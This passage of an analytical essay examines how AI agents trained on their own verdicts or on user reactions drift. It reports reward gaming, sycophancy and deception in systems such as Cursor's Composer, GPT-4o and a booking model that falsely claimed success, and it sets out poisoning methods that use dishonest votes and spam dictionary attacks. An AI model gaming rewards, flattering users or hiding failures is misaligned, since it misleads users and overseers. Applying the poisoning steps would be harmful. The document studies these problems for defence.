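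The experiment does not show that the assisted labels were worse. The themes are a matter of interpretation, and the suggestions may have pointed out some that annotators had overlooked. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that sorts short texts by attributes of the speaker, reports cases in which a model was right and the human had missed something. But the labels were no longer independent of the model they were used to grade. The annotators were crowdworkers, and specialists might be less influenced by suggestions.

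### Professional analysts

An email is either malicious or harmless, so a trial can measure whether anchoring causes errors. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails. One group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, while a control group saw neither. The agent had made no mistakes on the emails Bono collected, so he planted two in each queue, a "not malicious" verdict on a malicious email and a "malicious" verdict on a harmless one.

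Analysts who saw the false "not malicious" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, against 17% in the control group. Among those who saw the false "malicious" verdict, 54% were wrong about the email, against 48% of the control group, a gap that chance could easily explain. Each analyst judged only one email of each type, so these figures rest on little more than 50 judgments per group, but the first gap is too large to dismiss. Some of the reliance on the verdicts was reasonable, because Bono had told the analysts that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, compared with 80% of its "malicious" ones.

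Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless without showing them to analysts. Bono argues that the trial supports this practice, because analysts mostly agree with such verdicts and reviewing them takes time. This is a fair argument about analysts' time, but when the verdicts are used as training data, the practice removes the only check for attacks mislabelled as harmless. Even the anchored analysts caught 54% of the planted mislabelled attacks. Bono puts the agent's recall on large samples at about 80%, so roughly one malicious email in five would go into the archive as harmless.

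Automation bias, the wider tendency to rely too much on automated output, appears milder in other research. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine studies and no evidence in four. Most of the nine used crowdworkers or unfamiliar tasks. Studies of experts doing tasks close to their real work found a much weaker effect or none. Bono's trial is an exception because it found the effect among professional analysts on a realistic task, though in one direction only. A study that averaged over both kinds of error could miss such an effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise concludes that the bias varies with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability.

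The effort needed to correct an AI also affects how often people do it. Beck and colleagues gave 2,784 people tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. Some participants only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to enter the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but it also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was no lower. A bonus for accuracy had no clear effect, and people who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Since everyone saw an AI figure, the experiment does not measure how people would have done without one.

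The type of error made a larger difference. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. Similarly, an analyst who approves triage verdicts may notice a wrong username and miss a plausible but false explanation of a strange login. Disagreeing takes more effort than agreeing in triage too. Elastic's "Close Case: AI Correct" button completes the paperwork for an analyst who agrees, while one who disagrees has to investigate.

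### Recording disagreement and hiding the suggestion

Moderation tools can be designed to get more information from each review. *A Human-ML Collaboration Framework for Improving Video Content Reviews* (Deodhar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google system that marks the parts of a video likely to break a rule. In the first version, reviewers saw a graph of the model's scores but could not respond to it, so a report of no violation did not show whether the reviewer had watched the relevant part. The second version lets reviewers accept or reject each marked segment. A rejection is a clean negative label because a person has considered that segment and disagreed with the model.

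Reviewers accepted 35% of the marked segments, although the developers had set the model so that at least 40% of its suggestions should be right. Reviewers were evidently not approving everything. Of the violations that reviewers submitted, 56% did not overlap with any suggestion. The developers retrained the model on the new labels. They measured its improvement on labels that reviewers had made without suggestions, which avoids the inflated scores that Schroeder and colleagues found.

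A reject button produces labels only for what the model flagged, though. In triage, it would give clean negative labels for false alarms among the escalated alerts, but no labels for closed alerts unless analysts had to accept or reject those too.

A stricter approach hides the suggestion until the reviewer has decided. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this order reduced over-reliance on AI advice. WhoSaidIt used the same order for annotation, so the project kept both the first human judgment and the later comparison with the model. Similarly, in an early design of *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024), Reddit moderators could not see how colleagues had voted until they had voted themselves. But they could open a forecast of how each colleague was likely to vote, which might anchor them almost as much.

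Blind review takes longer. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) compared labeling with and without the model's labels visible, using two annotators and 40 short texts. Without the model's labels, agreement fell only slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers went back to showing them. With so few texts, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, and agreement is a poor measure of quality when both annotators see the same suggestions. Blind labels also contain errors. Koshy and colleagues cite an audit in which pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of comments. But these errors are less likely to match the agent's, so a second opinion can expose them.

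Suggestions can also counteract a human bias. In *Power Echoes* (2026), 50 people judged disputes between unequal parties, and some suggestions labelled as AI-generated moved them towards the weaker side. The researchers had based those suggestions on the judgments of real moderators, so the benefit came from other people's judgment, which an agent's own verdict does not provide.

### Errors that pass from one version to the next

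When developers retrain an agent repeatedly, each version can inherit some of the last one's errors and add its own. A simple recursion illustrates this. Let *m*(*t*) be the share of attacks that version *t* labels "benign". Let *b* be the base error, the share that a version would mislabel even after training on perfect labels. Let *a* be the carry-over, the extra share that the next version mislabels for each unit of *m*(*t*). Then

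*m*(*t* + 1) = min(1, *b* + *a* · *m*(*t*))

The rule is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. With *b* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.5, a first version trained on perfect labels mislabels 30% of attacks. The next three mislabel 45%, 52.5% and 56.25%. Setting *m*(*t* + 1) equal to *m*(*t*) gives the level at which the process settles:

*m*\* = *b* / (1 − *a*) = 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6

The agent would end up closing 12 of the 20 daily attacks, up from 6 at the start. The gap between the share it closes and the final share of 0.6 halves with each round, so it worsens most in the early rounds.

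If reviewers correct a share *c* of the mislabelled records before each retraining, the carry-over falls to *a*(1 − *c*). Correcting half of the records lowers it to 0.25, and the process settles at 0.3/0.75 = 0.4. The agent then closes 8 of the 20 attacks, and 4 of those stay in the file as "benign". Correcting every record would lower the share of attacks closed only to 0.3, because better labels do not remove the base error.

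The error rises to 1 when *a*(1 − *c*) + *b* is at least 1. With *b* = 0.3 and no corrections, this happens when *a* is at least 0.7. At *a* = 0.8, the fifth version mislabels every attack, and the file no longer contains any examples labelled "attack". Correcting half of the records would reduce the carry-over from 0.8 to 0.4, and the error would settle at 0.5.

Bono's trial gives a rough idea of *c*. Analysts caught 54% of the planted attacks when they saw the agent's verdict and 83% when they did not. If analysts reviewed every closed alert at those rates, with *a* = 0.5, the agent would eventually mislabel 39% of attacks with the verdict shown and 33% with it hidden. After correction, 18% and 6% of attacks, respectively, would still be mislabelled in the file. But if analysts reviewed only a tenth of closed alerts and corrected only those, the agent would eventually mislabel 55% of attacks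 even with the verdict hidden. In this illustration, the number of closed alerts reviewed matters more than whether the reviewer sees the verdict.

A single average also hides differences between attacks. The agent may keep catching familiar attacks while another kind disappears entirely from the "attack" class. *a* may also change, since attackers will favour whatever succeeds.

### When bias amplifies

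Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, analyse a similar process and prove a limit on it. Each round adds *h* records labelled by people and *k* records labelled by the current model to all the earlier data, and developers then train a new model on everything. "Bias" here means any statistic of interest, such as the share of images labelled "dog". Let *δ* be the most by which a newly trained model's bias can differ, on average, from the bias of its training data. Then, after any number of rounds, the model's bias differs from that of the original human labels by at most

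((*h* + *k*) / *h*) · *δ*

If the model labels half of the new records, the limit is 2*δ*. If it labels 80% of them, the limit is 5*δ*, and if it labels all of them (*h* = 0), there is no limit. The formula matches *b*/(1 − *a*) when the carry-over equals the model-labelled share, *k*/(*h* + *k*). The illustration's rise from 0.3 to 0.6 therefore corresponds to the model labelling half of the new records.

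The size of *δ* depends on how the model turns uncertainty into labels. Taori and Hashimoto imagine indistinguishable photographs of health workers, two-thirds of them nurses and the rest doctors. If the model always gives the likeliest answer, it labels every new picture "nurse", and the doctors gradually disappear from the data. If it instead chooses answers at random in proportion to their probability, it labels two-thirds of the pictures "nurse". This produces more mistakes on individual pictures but preserves the ratio of nurses to doctors.

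The experiments mostly fit the theory. In a dataset where half the images showed dogs, the share of "dog" predictions rose by less than one percentage point, even when the model labelled 80% of the new images. Image classifiers can behave like samplers on such data even though they always give their top answer. Accuracy improved over the 90 rounds because the dataset grew tenfold, so a developer who watched only accuracy would have missed the drift.

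The second dataset showed people in activities such as cooking. About 70% of the people in the selected activities were women, but the first model labelled 90% as women. After 16 rounds, this share rose to 97% when the model labelled 80% of new images, and to 95% when it labelled half of them. A steady supply of human labels did little to limit this bias because *δ* was large from the start.

In a third test, a small language model completed sentences. When it searched for the most likely text, the average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 in 13 rounds. When it sampled instead, the number rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. The result with search exceeded the predicted limit. Taori and Hashimoto had estimated *δ* from the first model alone, and they note that *δ* is not guaranteed to be stable with search.

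A triage agent resembles the model that always answers "nurse". If each alert of a certain kind has a 10% chance of being an attack, the agent closes them all. Closing nine in ten at random would preserve the balance of attacks and non-attacks in the labels, but it would make no sense as security practice. The company could instead store the agent's probability, 0.1, as the training label and leave the decision unchanged. This would help only if the probabilities were accurate, and they would be too low for attacks that the agent does not recognise.

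The human labels fit the theory less well. Taori and Hashimoto assume that people label a random sample of cases, but in the example of 1,000 alerts, the agent chose the 100 that analysts label. If those 100 were a random sample, *h*/(*h* + *k*) would be 10% and the limit would be 10*δ*. For any kind of attack whose alerts the agent always closes, *h* is zero and the theorem gives no limit. The proof also assumes that the mix of incoming cases stays the same, which is doubtful when attackers adapt.

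### Retraining that settles in the wrong place

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, allow the data to respond to the model in more general ways. They call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. Let *θ* stand for a model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that appears once the model is in use. Retraining chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model produced:

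*θ*(*t* + 1) = the *θ* that minimises the average loss over *D*(*θ*(*t*))

A model is stable if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

Here, changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data distribution by at most *ε*. The constant *γ* is a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and *β* is an upper limit on how fast the slope of the loss changes when the parameters or the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ*/*γ*, which corresponds to the carry-over *a*.

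If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never converge. In one of their examples, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the true outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates the theorem with the same warning. Large neural networks do not generally have a loss of the required shape, so the theorem does not guarantee that retraining an AI agent will converge.

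Retraining can converge to a poor model. Perdomo and colleagues show that a stable model can differ from the best one, though the two are close when the data respond only weakly to the model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the worst possible one whenever *ε* exceeds *γ*/(2*β*), yet retraining still converges as long as *ε* is below *γ*/*β*. When *ε* is between these two values, developers would see successive versions differ less and less while the model approached its worst setting.

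In the extreme case, a new model is trained only on real alerts labeled with the current agent's verdicts. A model that reproduces those labels exactly has zero loss, so every agent is stable under retraining, however bad it is. For example, retraining an agent that closed every alert unread would produce another that closes every alert, with a perfect score. Neither convergence nor low loss on this data can distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

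Most research on performative prediction concerns decisions that change actual outcomes as well as the records of them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two medical examples. A prediction that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, after which the patient dies. A prediction that a patient will return to hospital may lead to follow-up care that keeps them at home. In both cases the recorded outcome is real, whereas the label on an alert closed by a triage agent may be false. Low loss at a stable point therefore means that a lender's predictions match actual repayments, but for a triage agent trained on its own verdicts, it may mean only that its new verdicts match its earlier ones.

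### Replacing old data or keeping it

Generative models can also get worse when they are trained on text or images that earlier models produced. Researchers call this model collapse, and they disagree about how easily it happens. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises two central findings. Shumailov and colleagues reported in 2024 that indiscriminate training on generated data makes the rare cases in the original distribution disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported the same year that models can avoid collapse if generated data are added to the real data instead of replacing them.

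Later work supports both sides. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for a simple bell-shaped distribution when generated data fully replace real data, but argues that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. *A Markovian View of Iterative-Feedback Loops in Image Generative Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which an image generator produced badly distorted faces after five rounds of retraining, although 97% of the retraining images were real.

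Some of the disagreement is about how to define model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been with the same amount of natural data. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) counts a model as collapsed only if its performance on held-out examples falls. A model that stops improving but doesn't get worse can meet only the first definition.

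"Accumulating" data can also mean different things. In *ForTIFAI*'s (2025) set-up, developers keep all the real data, but its share falls from 100% to 15% over six stages as generated data is added. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) cites a proof that stability depends on keeping that share high enough. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds two conditions, the quality of the first model and the growth of the training set.

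In the earlier recursion, suppose that a company starts with one correctly labelled batch of alerts, keeps it, and adds an equal batch of agent-labelled alerts each round. With *b* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.5, the fifth version mislabels 45% of attacks, compared with 58% if each batch replaces the last. Both error rates eventually approach 60%, because the correct batch makes up an ever smaller share of the file. Keeping old records slows the rise in errors, but only a continuing supply of independent labels lowers the final level. A ten-year archive of an agent's verdicts is not "real data" in the sense that these theorems require.

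In another respect, triage records are safer than the data in this literature. The alerts come from real events, so the variety of inputs does not shrink when the labels are wrong. The collapse results apply more directly to agents that write code or customer replies, because their records contain the model's own output.

*When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested that case with four small code-writing models. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter selected 5,000 of them, and the researchers trained the model further on those. One filter accepted everything, one required the code to compile, and another used the model's own rating of its work. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, the table shows the share of attempts that passed the tests in two standard sets of programming problems.

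| Filter | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before retraining | 37.2% | 58.2% |
| None, after five rounds | 4.3% | 8.2% |
| Code must compile, after five rounds | 9.8% | 12.7% |
| Model's own rating, after five rounds | 12.2% | 7.1% |

All four models ended well below their starting point under every filter. Song and colleagues prove that self-review becomes worthless once a model gives the same rating to everything it is likely to write, because the filter then has no basis for choosing between outputs. They conclude that stable retraining needs outside verification. The proof supports their worry about self-review, but the experiments give less clear support for outside verification. Self-review gave the best final HumanEval+ score for three of the four models, and the compile check did not prevent the decline. Adding 5% fresh, verified code did not help in their test.

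The set-up was harsh, since each round trained almost entirely on generated code, and most of the reported comparisons are based on single runs. The compile check is also weak because a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. An outside check can remove only the errors it can detect. Similarly, an analyst who confirms only that a closed alert has complete paperwork can miss a wrong decision to close it.

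*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* describes a method that generates new questions, selects some of them, and has a separate verified labeller answer them. Each new version starts from the same base model and trains on all the verified data so far. Restarting prevents errors from persisting in the weights, and the separate labeller keeps the model's own answers out of the training data. For triage, the equivalent would be to let the agent propose which closed alerts to review again and have someone else decide what they were. Some of those alerts should still be chosen at random, because an agent is unlikely to propose attacks it does not recognise.

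## Learning from how users react

Developers can also train an agent on how people react to its actions. For example, a programmer may keep or delete an edit, and a customer may press thumbs up or write an angry reply. Because these reactions come from someone other than the agent, they avoid the circularity of training it on its own verdicts. They are also plentiful and easy to collect. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that agents should keep learning after release, concludes that developers who largely ignore this feedback give up performance indefinitely. But users can react only to what they see, and they sometimes approve of things that are wrong.

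### Rewards from accepted code

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains two models this way. The simpler one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain its reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer accepts with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

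0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A model that maximises this reward shows a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

Cursor's form of reinforcement learning needs user reactions to the current model's output, because reactions to an older version give a biased estimate of how to adjust the new one. Cursor therefore has to release each version to users before it can take the next training step. For Tab, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

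The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, programmers accepted roughly as many suggestions per request as before. Nearly all the improvement came from withholding suggestions they would have rejected. This helps, because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but it doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

The second model, Composer, is an agent that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

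1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model. One cycle collects billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.
2. Cursor's software converts the responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all the model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests to look for significant regressions.
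5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users, and the cycle starts again.

The tests include CursorBench, whose tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's engineers, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and then renamed it Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

In an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions, live training improved Composer 1.5 modestly. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. The first two figures measure reactions much like those Cursor trains on. Still, an edit that stays in the codebase is better evidence than a click on "accept", because someone has kept working with the code.

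Some faults appear long after the five-hour cycle ends. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a programmer discovers a bug after 30 days, Cursor could have released 144 more checkpoints by then. Payment companies wait weeks for chargebacks before they trust a label, but a five-hour cycle is too short for that.

Cursor uses live training to refine a model that is already good. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano explains that people would not use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, a company that supplies some of the computing infrastructure, adds that developers can run a simulated task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. With a live user, the model gets only one attempt, and a strange result disrupts that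 person's work.

The reactions also come from a selected group of users. Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview* states that the company does not train on data from customers who turn on Privacy Mode. Organisations with confidential code are therefore probably underrepresented, and their programmers may want different things from an agent.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer received a penalty for failing a task but none for making an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

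Cursor never rewarded broken calls, because it had discarded all those examples. The model probably made more of them because penalties made proper attempts at hard tasks less likely. The probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, so broken calls became more likely. In lending, missing outcomes are a side effect of the lender's decisions, whereas here training itself made the model more likely to act in ways that kept failures out of the data. Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by keeping broken calls as negative examples.

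In the other failure, Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it never wrote. Suppose, for illustration, that a good edit earns 1 and a bad one earns −1. An edit with a 40% chance of being good has an expected reward of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, while a question earns 0. The model does better by asking, even if the request was clear and the task was merely hard.

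Tab's reward has the same structure, but it works as intended because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked for a suggestion, whereas one who has given Composer a task wants an edit. Jackson and colleagues want the agent to ask when a request is ambiguous, but their reward never discouraged asking, and editing rates would have fallen steeply if they hadn't changed it. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, though they do not give the new formula.

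In the illustration, a penalty of 0.3 for a needless question would make the edit the better choice. Too high a penalty would bring back reckless edits. Cursor tests Composer 2 on ambiguous requests and on questions it should answer without changing the code, to check whether it edits too readily or too reluctantly.

A triage agent could go wrong in a similar way. If developers penalised it only when an analyst complained, closing an alert would almost never bring a penalty, since analysts rarely look at closed alerts.

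Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training than in simulation, because real users are trying to get something done and each attempted cheat becomes in effect a bug report. This is persuasive for faults that users notice, such as broken tool calls and needless questions, which are annoying and easy to count. But users may not complain about an edit that works but leaves a security hole.

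### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more public failure with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, which it released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good advice. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

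OpenAI trains such models on several rewards, such as for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes involved memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish a measurement of how much the ratings contributed.

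The tests before release mostly looked good, but none of those OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a small A/B test, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users. The A/B test was not an independent check. Its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had added to training, so a model that won approval by flattery would do well in both training and the test.

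OpenAI said afterwards that it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help where people come to regret an answer, but a user who never discovers an error can stay satisfied.

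An experiment at Meta gives cleaner evidence about the effect of user approval, because the researchers varied only the weight given to approval. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reactions that people can leave on messages from the Meta AI chatbot. About 0.1% of messages receive one. They trained a model to predict hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million live prompts each.

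| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million messages. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had not finished. Han and colleagues say the chatbot gained hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score.

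Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the predictor's average score correlated strongly (0.95) with the change in hearts that users gave. But it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it marked down some justified refusals. Predicting hearts more accurately would not solve this, because hearts mostly measure a warm tone.

Users can even approve of conversations that may harm them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined feedback on conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and found that those flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, in ways the user might regret, received thumbs up at a higher rate than the baseline.

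### Votes cast to change the model

Some users may vote dishonestly to change what the model tells everyone else. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether someone with an ordinary account could do this. The attacker cannot write training examples directly, because the model writes every answer, but can phrase requests so that the model sometimes states a chosen falsehood and sometimes the truth, then vote for the falsehood and against the truth. Training on these votes makes the model more likely to state the falsehood, including when other people ask ordinary questions.

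The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and 2,000 feedback examples, of which 10% were malicious. The researchers invented an animal and asked the model questions that each offered a true and a false statement about it. The model chose the false statement 5% of the time before the attack and 51% of the time afterwards, or 65% when the attacker's requests had also included the question other users would ask. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer checking only for lost ability would not have noticed the attack.

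Adding honest feedback gave little protection. In a test with false financial news, the model chose the false headline 34% of the time before the attack. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 honest ones, it still did so 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the malicious votes push the model in the same direction, while honest votes on unrelated subjects do little to oppose them. If so, the attack's success depends more on the number of malicious votes than on their share of the feedback.

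The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. With 2,000 examples, it had no such effect on answers about the invented animal or the financial news. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, only 16% of the answers contained the falsehood in preliminary tests. Insecure programming was the exception, with 60% of the model's solutions switching off a check that protects internet connections from interception after only 200 malicious examples. The model could already write such code, so the votes only had to make it do so more often. This is the most worrying result for coding agents, because a user who wants a working program may well accept the code.

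The study does not show that the attack would work on a commercial system. The researchers simulated the feedback process with small models and had no access to the safeguards that companies use. They did find that GPT-5, a much larger model, produced the chosen falsehood on request 43% of the time, but they did not train it on the votes. The training method also mattered. With one that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the reported figures were only 11% for the two-choice questions and 5% for open answers, so their description of the effects as "comparable" seems generous. A company could also limit how many votes it counts from one account, although an attacker with many accounts could get around that. Attackers could use false reports and appeals in content moderation in a similar way.

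### What a reaction can show

Reactions are hard to interpret even when everyone is honest. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a satisfied user may not copy an answer, and that some kinds of answers are more likely to get a reaction than others. *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the software project RLinf reproduced Cursor's Tab training. RLinf counted a suggestion as rejected if the programmer did not press Tab within 10 seconds, so a correct suggestion would count as rejected if the programmer spent 11 seconds checking it. The reported 52% improvement came from another language model's ratings, so it does not show how well real reactions would work.

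Written replies carry more information than clicks. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to use them without a separate reward model. Let *x* be the request, *y* a word in the model's answer and *o* the user's next message. The training signal for that word is

log *P*(*y* | *x*, *o*) − log *P*(*y* | *x*)

where both probabilities also take account of the words before *y*. If a user asks for a plain yes or no, gets a whole sentence and complains, the extra words become less probable once the model has read the complaint. Their signal is negative, so training discourages them. The method can thus locate the fault within an answer, which a thumbs-down cannot do. It still depends on the complaint being fair.

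Evidence on how much users' replies help is mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that using the content of users' feedback improved results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Users also object when a model correctly refuses a request. *WildReward* (2026) corrected for this when turning follow-up messages into satisfaction labels, and its model then did significantly better on safety tests.

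None of these methods helps when the user cannot see the mistake. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained a small model to book tickets for simulated users. The users could not see that the booking tool had failed, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk people out of travelling. In another test, where the model acted as a therapist, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and treated the rest normally, so an average over all users would hide most of the harm. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped in some cases and led to subtler manipulation in others. The researchers designed the users to be exploitable, so the experiments show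 that training can produce this behaviour but don't measure how often it does.

A simple calculation illustrates how acceptance and correctness can part ways. Let *c* be the share of an agent's edits that are correct, and suppose that users accept a share *g* of correct edits and a share *w* of wrong ones. The acceptance rate is

*A* = *cg* + (1 − *c*)*w*

Suppose 80% of edits are correct (*c* = 0.8), and users accept 95% of the correct edits (*g* = 0.95) and 50% of the wrong ones (*w* = 0.5). Users then accept 86% of all edits. Now suppose a new version is slightly less accurate (*c* = 0.78), but its wrong edits look more convincing, so users accept 70% of them (*w* = 0.7). Acceptance rises to 89.5%, while the share of all edits that are wrong but accepted rises from 10% to 15.4%. An A/B test of acceptance would favour the new version.

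Cursor's measure of whether edits persist should lower *w*, because programmers find some errors as they continue working. To catch the errors they miss, the company needs evidence from outside the loop. It could have engineers review a random sample of accepted edits without telling them which checkpoint produced each one. It could then withhold a release if the share of wrong edits has risen.

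## False records planted in detection and moderation data

Security and moderation systems are unusually exposed because attackers can create the material these systems learn from, whereas someone who votes dishonestly on a chatbot's answers can only react to what the chatbot writes. A spam filter has to learn from spam, a malware detector from malicious programs, and a moderation model from abusive posts and the complaints users file about them. Defenders cannot refuse material from hostile senders, because the system needs to recognise it. There is also too much for people to check. Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, cite an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day.

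Attackers plant records with three aims. A fraudster may want a spam filter to miss one scam email (a false negative) so that it reaches its victim. A business may want the filter to block a few well-chosen harmless messages from a competitor (false positives). A spammer may want the filter to make so many mistakes that people switch it off.

A planted record has an effect only if the defender collects it, a person or machine gives it a label that suits the attacker, and it gets through any filtering. The finished dataset must then contain enough such records to change the model. Attackers can also get an agent to write the misleading record in its own trace, but attacks through emails, files and user reports have a longer history.

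### Spam filters

In an early experiment, published in 2008 as *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation regularly retrained the filter on all its incoming mail. They also assumed that the attacker could write the body of an email but not its headers, and that the organisation would correctly label every attack email as spam.

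SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Let *s*(*w*) be the share of spam messages that contain the word *w*, and *h*(*w*) the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Before some smoothing for rare words, the score is

*P*(*w*) = *s*(*w*) / (*s*(*w*) + *h*(*w*))

The filter combines the scores of the most indicative words and labels the message legitimate, spam or unsure. An attacker can send spam that contains a whole dictionary, so that ordinary words become associated with spam. Nelson and colleagues call this a dictionary attack.

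Suppose the training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "plumbing" appears in one spam message and ten legitimate ones. Its spam score is 0.09. After 101 dictionary emails are added as spam, 102 of the 5,101 spam messages contain the word, and its score is 0.91. The same emails would raise the score of a more common word, one that appeared in 100 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, only from 0.09 to 0.16. The attack works because most legitimate emails contain some of the rarer words.

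In the experiment, 101 attack emails in a training set of 10,000, or about 1%, made the filter so unreliable that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it. The attack emails were very long, so they made up more than 1% of the text. When they were 2% of messages, one version of the attack contained 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length would probably have weakened the attack, although Nelson and colleagues expected attackers to adapt to such checks.

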